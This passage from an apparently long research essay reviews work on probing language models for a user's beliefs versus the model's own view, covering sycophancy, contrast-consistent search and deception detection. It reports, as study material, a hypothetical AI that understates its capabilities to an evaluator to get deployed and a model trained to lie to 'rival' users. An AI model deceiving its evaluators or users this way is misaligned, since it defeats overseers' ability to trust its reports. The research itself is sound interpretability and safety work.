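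*Agent Incentives* (2021) describes a similar incentive in a content recommender scored on clicks. The recommender can get more clicks by changing users' opinions, which gives it what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. The paper proposes rewarding predicted clicks instead, using a model of users' original opinions, so that changing the opinions no longer helps. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that this may not work if developers fitted the model to past clicks. The predictions may then already reflect how recommendations change people, and the recommender can still end up influencing users in a goal-directed way. Replacing the user's verdict with a predicted verdict could fail for the same reason.

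### When the labeller and the system hold different models

Friedl and colleagues' scoring rule assumes that the evaluator gives an honest best guess based on a correct model of the world. They acknowledge that this is too optimistic, and suggest dropping the assumption by using the framework in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025). A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a causal influence diagram with several agents. Ordinarily, all the agents share one correct model of the situation, and all of them know this. In the incomplete-information version, each agent has its own model, which includes beliefs about the other agents' models, and these can be wrong.

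Foxabbott and colleagues illustrate this with a person who evaluates an AI system before deciding whether to deploy it. The system's capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and it chooses which level to report. It gets 1 point if the person deploys it and loses 1 if not. The person can see its true capabilities and wants to deploy it only if its report is honest. But the system believes the person is checking for dangerous capabilities and can learn about them only from its report. So it always reports low capabilities, expecting to be deployed. When its capabilities are high, the person sees the lie and refuses. The system therefore averages 0.8 points, but would have averaged 1 by reporting honestly.

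The labeller who takes every "thanks" as a sign of conviction has a mistaken model in the same way. Mistakes that come from a stable model of people are likely to follow a pattern, which is the condition for Theorem 5.1. In the evaluation game, the system can also misjudge the labeller, and its answer then matches neither its own estimate of the user's belief nor the labeller's conclusion. Feedback should correct this on the training conversations, but perhaps not on new ones.

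To simulate a labeller by explicit reasoning, a system has to represent what the labeller believes about what the user believes. Foxabbott and colleagues allow for agents that stop after a limited number of levels of belief, and work out each agent's best response by starting at the deepest level. A system that stops at the user's belief could still behave like a labeller simulator if it learned a shortcut, such as answering "convinced" after a thank-you, so limited reasoning about other minds gives little protection. Foxabbott and colleagues name ELK as a use for their framework but do not derive an ELK theorem, and Friedl and colleagues leave the extension to future work.

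People and the system may not divide up the world in the same way. Friedl and colleagues assume that the environment and the agent's model share the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. But an assistant might represent only which explanations a user is likely to accept, with nothing that corresponds exactly to "believes the function works". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that several attributions of belief can predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which one a system really holds. The same could be true of users, in which case a request for the system's best guess about $B$ would have no definite answer.

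### Whether training is really indifferent

Indifference is the easiest assumption in Theorem 5.2 to challenge. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and an honest reporter might be simpler than one that imitates a person's mistakes. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite research in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors but copied others. They argue that models are especially prone to learning systematic errors, because a simple bad rule can account for many labels.

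Harris and colleagues tested a way to shift this balance using one-digit addition problems. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether a user's answer was correct, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of incorrect answers. The researchers then added to each training prompt a description of how suggestible the evaluator was, and after training they described the evaluator as not suggestible at all. The error rate fell to 21.6%. With randomly shuffled descriptions it was 47.6%, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

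The experiment shows that developers can influence which rule a model learns from flawed feedback, at least if they know how the feedback is flawed. But the improvement was unreliable. Across nine training runs that differed only in random seed, the model learned to use the description in six and kept agreeing with users in three. The experiment is not a clean test of Theorem 5.2, because the feedback contained errors and the model probably earned less reward in the runs that failed.

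Friedl and colleagues also call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A hidden preference for honesty would therefore not refute the theorem until someone showed that the preference existed. For questions about users, a preference for simplicity might even favour an own-view error, if the system's own view is the easier one to find.

Testing the finished system's answers cannot fully replace that knowledge. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if two hypotheses about a system predict the same behaviour in every situation an evaluator tests but different behaviour elsewhere, the tests cannot determine which is right. The theorem concerns systems that may detect when they are being evaluated, and the paper presents it as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. More varied tests still help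 because they leave fewer situations in which the hypotheses can differ.

### Whether a probe escapes

The impossibility result from Friedl and colleagues, who suggest interpretability methods as a source of feedback, covers training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. Strictly, the theorem does not apply to a probe, because a probe is trained on activations. But researchers still need labels to choose the probe's weights. If two probes have the same loss on those labels, one may output the user's belief and the other the system's own view, and researchers cannot use the labels to tell which is which.

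A simplified calculation shows what might decide instead. Let $u$ be the system's estimate of the user's belief and $w$ its own view, each $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false. Suppose that they appear in separate, perpendicular directions of the activations with strengths $s_u$ and $s_w$. A linear probe with weights $p$ and $q$ on these directions computes the score

$$p\,s_u u + q\,s_w w,$$

and answers "true" if the score is positive. If $u = w$ in every training conversation, the loss depends only on the sum $p\,s_u + q\,s_w$, so endlessly many pairs of weights tie. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero will raise them in proportion to $s_u$ and $s_w$. In a new conversation where the user is mistaken and $w = -u$, the score is then

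$$k\,(s_u^2 - s_w^2)\,u$$

for some positive $k$. The probe reports the user's belief if that is the stronger signal, and makes an own-view error if the system's own view is stronger. So this training is not indifferent, but its preference has nothing to do with the question the researchers wanted answered. Real activations contain many other signals, and even a few training conversations in which $u$ and $w$ differ would give the labels some say.

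Linear probes have an advantage when the labeller makes mistakes. Theorem 5.1 assumes an agent capable enough to exploit any learnable pattern, while a linear probe can use only what a weighted sum of the activations can recover. The probe may therefore be unable to simulate the labeller unless the activations already contain something close to the labeller's conclusion. A decoder has far more capacity to simulate the labeller.

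## Experiments that separate what the user believes from what is true

Researchers can tell whether a probe detects users' beliefs or the system's own view only if users hold different beliefs about the same fact. Harshil Kamdar generated conversations with such users for *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, a personal research post from December 2025. The post covers one small model, a compressed version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters.

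### Two probes on the same conversations

Kamdar started with 121 facts, many of which people often get wrong, such as whether honey goes bad and whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. For each one, GPT-5-mini played users who believed a claim, disbelieved it or were unsure. Each combination of fact and belief had four conversations, for a total of 1,452. The users were supposed to reveal what they thought without announcing it in words such as "I believe".

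One probe learned to predict the user's belief from Qwen's activations, and another learned to predict whether the claim was true. In the simpler test, both probes read the activations at the end of the message in which the user revealed the belief. In the harder test, the conversation moved to an unrelated topic for three to six turns before the user returned with a neutral question, and the probes read the activations at the end of that question. Kamdar tested both probes on facts that were not in their training data. A baseline classifier made the same predictions from word counts, giving more weight to rarer words.

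| Accuracy on new facts | User probe | Word counts, user's belief | World probe | Word counts, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the user reveals the belief | 93.1% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| After off-topic turns | 81.7% | 57.9% | 78.3% | 54.5% |

In the simpler test, word counts alone did nearly as well as the user probe. The harder test is more informative because the word-count baseline fell to 57.9%, while the probe fell only to 81.7%. But part of this gap may come from off-topic words diluting the baseline's counts. The revealing words were still in the conversation, and a system that looked back at the right message could use them.

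### Why knowing the fact is not enough

Each fact appears in 12 conversations, four with each kind of user. A probe that responded only to the fact would give the same answer in all 12 and be right in four, so its accuracy would be one third no matter how well it could tell whether the claim was true. Kamdar's balanced design removes the advantage that let the own-view read-out reach 95% in the earlier worked example. Balancing the training cases in this way is also a possible remedy.

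The user probe could still make own-view errors some of the time. Suppose it returned the system's own view in a share $q$ of conversations, spread evenly over the three kinds of user, and the right answer in the rest. It would be right by luck in a third of the own-view cases, so

$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - q) + \frac{q}{3} = 1 - \frac{2q}{3}.$$

With an accuracy of 81.7%, $q$ could be as high as 0.27. Ruling this out would require checking whether the probe's mistakes match the system's view more often than expected by chance.

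A second experiment gives stronger evidence against the own-view error. A language model uses attention to draw on its activations at earlier tokens (words or parts of words) while it processes a later one. Kamdar blocked attention from the final token to the message in which the user had revealed the belief, and retrained both probes with the block in place. The user probe's accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the one third expected by chance. The world probe's accuracy stayed above 80%, presumably because the user's last question mentioned the subject again. If the user probe had been reading Qwen's own view of the fact, its accuracy should have stayed high too.

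The world probe's labels recorded the truth, not Qwen's view, so the two probes separate the user's belief from the facts but not from Qwen's own view. That view will differ from the facts wherever Qwen shares a common misconception.

Kamdar also tried to change Qwen's answers by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. The vector pointed from users who disbelieved a claim towards users who believed it. Adding it had no reliable effect on the tone or length of the answers, possibly because this direction varied greatly from fact to fact. The average cosine similarity between the directions for different facts was about 0.15, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Copying activations from one conversation into another had no consistent effect either, though that may have been due to a bug.

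Unlike Chen and colleagues' experiments with demographic traits, Kamdar's show only that the user's belief can be recovered from Qwen's activations, not that Qwen's answers depend on it.

### Earlier experiments with characters in stories

Most of the earlier research used fictional characters instead of users. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, another small model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers paired each version with two statements, that the pitcher contains almond milk and that it contains oat milk, and labelled each statement true or false from Noor's point of view and from that of an all-knowing observer. For both statements, the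 two labels agree if Noor sees the swap and disagree if she misses it.

A probe that always reported the observer's view would therefore be right about Noor's view half the time. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the components that carry out attention in parallel. Probes on many heads recovered the observer's view accurately. Most did no better than chance on the character's view, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

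Those heads matter because a linear probe could not have worked out Noor's belief from simpler ingredients. Let $o$ be $1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, and let $s$ be $1$ if Noor saw the swap and $-1$ if she missed it. The label from Noor's point of view is then the product,

$$n = o \times s.$$

A weighted sum of $o$ and $s$, with any cut-off, gives the right answer in at most three of the four combinations, or 75% of cases. A probe can do better only if the network has already combined the two in its activations. This calculation is simplified, because real activations contain many other things, but it suggests that the probe was not inferring Noor's belief by itself, as a labeller simulator would.

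Mistral's own answers were much less accurate than the best probes. When Zhu and colleagues asked it two-option questions about what characters believed, it got 95% right when the belief was true and 33% when it was false. Guessing would give 50%, so on the false-belief questions the model was mostly answering with what was actually true. This looks like an own-view error in the model's answers, even though some of its attention heads carried the right information.

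Steering the activations towards "the character believes this and the observer does not" raised accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 66% but lowered it on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Steering in a random direction barely changed either. Steering only towards the character's belief did not help, but steering away from the observer's view raised accuracy on false beliefs to 49%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong signal for the observer's view was masking the character's.

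In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) ran similar probes on 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Even on the smallest model, a probe recovered the observer's view 95% of the time. For the character's view, the best probes reached about 80% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 60% on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Further training to follow instructions or hold conversations raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

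A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might fit almost any set of labels, so Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. These performed at chance. On the real labels, probes limited to a few of the main directions of variation in the activations kept most of their accuracy. The researchers take these results as evidence that the probes had found structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations.

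The shuffled labels support only the weaker conclusion that the probes could not fit arbitrary labels. Shuffling destroys every connection between story and label, including spurious ones, so a probe that relied on a spurious connection would also fall to chance. The protection against own-view errors comes from pairing each story in which the character sees the change with one in which the character misses it.

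Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or adding an irrelevant second statement, lowered the probes' accuracy on the character's view, while accuracy on the observer's view stayed at about 95% or higher. This fits the earlier guess that the system's own view is the stronger signal, which would make own-view errors more likely.

Bortoletto and colleagues had more success with steering than Kamdar. They averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong statements of a character's belief, then added this average to the model's activations as it answered. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, accuracy rose from 56% to 94% on false beliefs and from 84% to 97% on true beliefs. So these models' answers can depend on this kind of direction, at least when the beliefs belong to characters in short stories.

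### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from a story to an answer about a character's belief. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model they studied, the process works roughly as follows:

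1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first", while Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second".
2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the position of the word "beer", where they serve as an address. The mark for the beer, "first drink", sits beside them.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. These copies act as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back "first drink".
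4. "First drink" then acts as a second pointer. Attention matches it to the same mark at the word "beer" and brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. To test the account, they ran the model on two stories and copied the activations at the last token from one run into the other. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the answer to its question is "coffee". In the second story, the answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned there. Copying the activations from the second run into the first after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases they tested. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is correct for neither question, because the activations at that stage contained "first drink" but not yet the word "tea". The model therefore fetched the first drink from the original story.

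Another lookback handles what one character can see another do. If the story says that Bob cannot observe Carla, the right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown", even though the text says the cup contains coffee. If the story says that he can observe her, the model looks back to that sentence while processing the question and adds what Carla knows to what Bob knows. A model making an own-view error would answer "coffee" in both cases.

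This is the most detailed account of belief tracking among these experiments, but the test conditions were favourable. The prompt told the model to track each character's beliefs and explained when a character forms one. Prakash and colleagues studied only cases that the model answered correctly, and only three of the 15 models they screened exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without statements about who could observe whom. The characters in these stories are also only ignorant of facts, although the researchers found the same mechanism in stories like those Zhu and colleagues used, where characters hold false beliefs.

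### Stored or retrieved

Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to look things up because it processes text in order, before it has seen the questions that will follow. Storing useful information for later retrieval therefore makes more sense than working out every possible answer in advance. Kamdar interprets the masking result in the same way. After the off-topic turns, the user probe's accuracy depended on Qwen having access to the original message.

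Qwen may still have stored something about the user's belief despite this result. Attention retrieves activations, and by the later layers the activations at the original message may already encode what the user thinks. A probe could read the belief there with 93.1% accuracy. Qwen might have inferred the belief at the message and retrieved it later, or it might have gone back to the words and interpreted them again. Blocking attention to the message prevents both, so the experiment cannot distinguish them.

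What a probe finds in a user model depends on where and when it is applied. A probe that finds nothing halfway through an off-topic exchange might find the user's belief a few tokens later, once the conversation makes that belief relevant and the system retrieves it. Finding nothing at one token is therefore weak evidence that the system has no estimate of what the user believes.

Retrieval also makes it harder to judge intent. Asking a system what its user believes may prompt it to retrieve or work out a belief that played no part in its earlier reply, much as the programmer first thinks about empty lists when a researcher asks about them. Reading the activations from the original reply avoids this problem. Kamdar's probes came close to this by reading the belief at the end of a neutral question, before the reply and without anyone asking about the belief. But because the steering failed,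 it remains unclear whether the belief influenced what Qwen said next.

It still seems reasonable to call a belief part of the user model if the system retrieves it while producing a reply and the reply depends on it. However, this weakens one advantage of using the user model to judge deception, which is that the model exists before anyone decides to investigate. Perhaps only the information used to build it exists beforehand. If a system forms a new estimate of the user's beliefs each time, differently worded questions could also produce different estimates, with no stored estimate to check them against.

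### Asking the model what the user believes

The simplest way to learn what a model takes its user to believe is to ask it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions built from 1,000 sentences, half true and half deliberately falsified. In one task, a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

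The researchers later published results for 24 models. GPT-4o gave the right answer for 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones, according to Dolan (2025), *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models often corrected a false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it, as Nature Asia also reports. In these cases they answered a question about the user with a claim about the world, which is how an own-view error appears in conversation.

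James Zou, the senior researcher, concluded that language models "do not have a good mental model of the users". But Dolan also reports that newer models correctly acknowledged 95% of false beliefs held by someone called James or Mary, compared with 62.6% of those held by the user. A model that could not represent false beliefs would have failed in both cases. The gap between the two figures also means that success with Noor or Bob in the story experiments may not carry over to the user.

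In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer another explanation: models mistake a question about the belief for a question about the fact. They extended the tests in *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* to 10 models. Average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones with the phrase "I believe", and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember".

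With "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and accuracy was about 14 points higher for false claims. A model that fact-checks the claim would produce this pattern. It tends to answer yes when the claim is false, because the doubt is then justified, and no when the claim is true, even though the user has just said that they doubt it.

The reasoning that models wrote before answering supports the same conclusion. A language model sorted 9,000 samples of this reasoning by their main approach and classified 42.9% as fact-checking. For false claims, these samples led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. Some prompts might encourage fact-checking and also be harder for other reasons, so Nguyen and Salim changed the instructions directly. They told models that fact-checking was required, optional, or not their job.

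| Accuracy on false claims | No added instruction | Must fact-check | May fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Telling models not to fact-check helped with every group of phrases, and some models improved a lot. With "I believe", the largest Qwen model by total parameters went from 33% to 96% on false claims. The largest Gemma model already scored 97% without the instruction. This is good evidence that models often fail at the task for reasons other than an inability to keep track of what the user said.

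Success on this test is weaker evidence that a model tracks the user's belief. Because the right answer is always yes, a model that agreed with everything would get full marks. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options and found that a preference for the first option did not explain the results, but a general tendency to agree could still account for part of the improvement. They suggest adding questions such as "Do I not believe X?", which would help separate this tendency from tracking the user's belief. Users in the test also state their beliefs outright, which a deceived user will rarely do, so a model can succeed by repeating what it has just read.

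In another experiment, Nguyen and Salim more directly addressed the tendency to agree by reducing how much models attended to the claim while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When the model was asked whether the same kind of false claims were true, its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not simply become more agreeable. But none of the other nine models improved by more than about one percentage point on average across true and false claims.

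Phrasing also affects answers about characters in stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 models and found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when the text said "John thinks" than when it described where John looked. A model's stated answer therefore reflects the wording as well as the belief being measured.

More capable models have narrowed the gap with humans but not closed it. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a strict score that requires a model to answer several versions of the same underlying question correctly. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3, while GPT-5.5 reached 67.4 and people scored 87.5. Models did worse on questions that required a list of people than on a two-option question about one person's belief. One correct answer about what someone believes is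 therefore still weak evidence that a model will answer consistently when the question changes.

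## Experiments on whether truth probes pick up a person's opinion

The user-view error occurs when a probe for the system's view returns the user's view instead. The first experiments relevant to this error used characters named in the prompt, because researchers can easily make a character disagree with the facts. More recent experiments vary an opinion that the user states.

### Moving a probe from Alice to Bob

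In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. In the addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 21 + 34 = 55 and accepts 21 + 34 = 65.

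The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone. In every training case, the correct answer matches the model's output, so a probe that predicts Alice's answers could be tracking either one. If the model has context-independent knowledge, meaning a representation of the correct answer that persists whoever the prompt names, the probe might still predict the correct answers on Bob's prompts. If the probe has learned a context-dependent representation, which follows the model's output, it will predict Bob's mistakes instead.

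Probes on the middle layers usually kept giving correct answers, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to incorrect ones. In the reverse test, probes trained on Bob's answers and applied to Alice's prompts also gave readings that did not follow the model's output. This suggests that the middle layers represent both answers, whichever character the prompt names.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. They then calculated how much of the gap between a poor probe and a good one each method recovered:

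$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

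These results depend on reading the right layer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that came close to the best performance on the training questions. Choosing the top-scoring layer instead might have given them a late one that follows the output, and Alice's prompts would not have revealed this.

A newer experiment also found a difference between layers. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, to users who called themselves allies and to tell rivals the opposite. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the final layer, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. The model still seemed to represent the truth, since the same kind of probe scored 1.000 at some earlier layers, and a probe fitted to both allies and rivals scored 1.000 at the final layer too.

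Jayabahu attributes the result to the same ambiguity as in Alice's prompts, since with allies the true bit and the answer the task calls for are identical. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the task's answer must add up to one. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the successful probes may have read a retained copy of it rather than something the model had inferred.

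In both experiments, the competing signal is the answer the model gives or should give, and neither Bob nor the rival states an opinion about the question. The results are therefore only indirectly relevant to the user-view error. If a model defers to its user, a probe on a late layer may return the user's opinion only because the model is about to output it.

### An opinion stated in the prompt

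A probe trained without labels has no labeller to simulate. Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed finding such a probe through the logic of truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), gives a model each question twice, once followed by "yes" ($x^+$) and once by "no" ($x^-$). It then looks for a probe $p$ whose two probabilities add up to one without both sitting near one half. For each question, the loss is

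$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss cannot single out knowledge. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of the questions, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether the user would answer yes. If a probe outputs $h$ for $x^+$ and $1-h$ for $x^-$, the first term of the loss is zero because the two outputs add up to one, and the second is zero because one of the outputs is zero. A probe that perfectly tracks the user's opinion therefore gets the same loss as one that perfectly tracks the truth. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it.

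The experiments showed that training can produce a probe that tracks a person's opinion. The main model was Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, and one task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review the researchers inserted a sentence giving her opinion, which they chose at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

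In a subtler version, the prompt showed that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give for company texts, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights. The other two unsupervised methods mostly got the topic right.

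Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not have detected Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in her sentence matched the word at the end of the prompt. The company experiment rules out that explanation, but a probe that merely flipped its answer for company texts would produce the same result. In either case, the probe does not track the truth, which is enough to refute the claim made for CCS.

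Mallen and colleagues had more success with CCS when they trained it only on Alice's easy questions. The resulting probe rarely followed the model's output and recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. When they trained it on everyone's questions, as its design allows, it recovered only 15%. This fits the findings of Farquhar and colleagues, since including Bob's questions gives the method other prominent differences to find.

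Burns had anticipated that a method searching for truth might instead find what a person would say. He argued that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, including its own view and what a human would say. He thought researchers could find all of them and then use a little more information to identify the model's own view. For example, on questions too hard for any person, the feature for what a human would say should be near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should remain confident.

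Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A chat assistant can also benefit from representing its current user's opinions. Burns's test works less well for those opinions, because a particular user can be certain and wrong about a very hard question even if people in general are undecided.

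Unsupervised methods have become more accurate since then. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report an algorithm that is competitive with training on human labels on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But this result doesn't show whether such a method would pick out the truth or the user's opinion if every prompt included that opinion.

### When a changed reading is correct

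A probe that returns the user's opinion may still be working correctly, because the system may have come to share that opinion. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how truth probes respond to earlier text in the prompt. For example, the premise that four children are playing in some water should make a reader more confident that the children are wet. The probes generally responded to such premises, but they also responded to unrelated premises and to strings of random characters. Some of the change in a probe's reading after a user speaks may therefore have nothing to do with what the user said.

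According to Schouten and colleagues, a model can accept a premise because the text asserts it, or it can rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. If a chat assistant accepts claims because its user asserts them, an accurate reading of its view will agree with the user. The researchers also moved a premise's activations along a probe's direction and checked whether the probe's reading for the hypothesis changed. The results suggest that models use these directions, among other things, to draw conclusions from context.

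The same question arises when a model plays a person. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They compared statements the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, with statements the character would have rejected. Both kinds were false by modern standards. They used truth probes to read the model's view and ran two behavioural tests. In one, they asked the model whether it was sure after it had asserted a false claim. In the other, they checked whether it used the claim in later reasoning.

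The methods ranged from prompting to Open Character Training, which trains a model on a character's worldview and on its descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. In the table, a shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 equals the distance between a typical false statement and a typical true one.

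| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row uses different statements. Its shift is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, which moved the most. Prompting alone made the model identify as the character every time, yet it changed the truth reading little. If the probes had tracked the view of whoever was speaking, the character's false beliefs should have scored as true. The setup also gives some incidental evidence about users, because the researchers put each statement in the user's turn. The probe still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92. However, raising the score of everything a user asserts by the same amount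 would not change that ranking, and chat formatting did shift the probe's scores overall.

The character did have some effect on the probes' scores. Once the role-play began, false claims that the character would have believed scored higher than other false claims, after adjusting for their scores beforehand. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that the probe was not just detecting what the character would say, because the direction that separates the two kinds of false claim was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because two perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores if the activations tend to vary along both at once.

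Sturgeon and colleagues warn that partial changes like those under Open Character Training would cause errors in a deception detector designed for fixed beliefs, much as Gemini's adopted identity would.

### When the opinion belongs to the user

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Agreement differed by at most 4.4% depending on whether users presented themselves as beginners or as advanced. If the models were treating the opinions as evidence, an advanced user's opinion should presumably have counted for more than a beginner's. This suggests that much of the agreement does not come from models revising their answers based on evidence.

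A model may agree with a user because the user is right, so agreement alone is not a sign of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) labels agreement with a correct claim as genuine, as when a user says that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model agrees. To separate genuine agreement from sycophancy, an experiment needs some users to be right and others to be wrong.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced how a user's opinion influences a model's answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four-choice science questions with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion but answered with the user's wrong choice when the opinion was included. A third version had no opinion but swapped the letters of two choices,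 so that the model's answer changed for a reason unrelated to a user's opinion.

The researchers then copied activations at the last token from the original version into the other two, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original answer came back. In the version with swapped letters, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model begins to settle on an answer. In the version with the user's opinion, copying began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. So the opinion affects the activations several layers before the model chooses an answer, and then biases the choice.

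Probes on individual attention heads showed the same division. A group of early heads carried the user's answer but not the correct one. A group of late heads carried the correct answer when the user gave no opinion, and the user's wrong answer when the user gave one. A truth probe trained on those late heads with neutral questions would probably return the user's opinion whenever the model's answer follows it. This is an inference, because the researchers trained separate probes for questions with and without a user opinion, but it fits the earlier results on Bob and on rivals.

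It would still be unclear whether that probe was reading the user's opinion or the model's answer, since the two coincide in every conversation that Chen, Ying and colleagues kept. Conversations in which the model holds firm can separate them:

| The user is wrong and the model... | Model's original view | Model's answer | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives in | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| holds firm | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

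A probe is much more likely to be reporting the user's view if it is wrong even when the model keeps its correct answer than if it is wrong only when the model switches to the user's mistaken one. In the second case, the probe may be following the model's output, or correctly reporting that the model's belief has changed.

Some evidence suggests that deference and truth have separate representations. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) replied to models' answers with doubts such as "are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B gave up 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B gave up 51.7%. The researchers trained probes to recognise when a model had given way, then used the probes' directions to steer a small number of attention heads. This cut the rates to 34.4% and 25.0%. The directions overlapped only a little with known truth directions, which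 suggests that an ordinary truth probe is not actually detecting deference, though the caution about perpendicular directions applies here too.

### Whether the probes read beliefs at all

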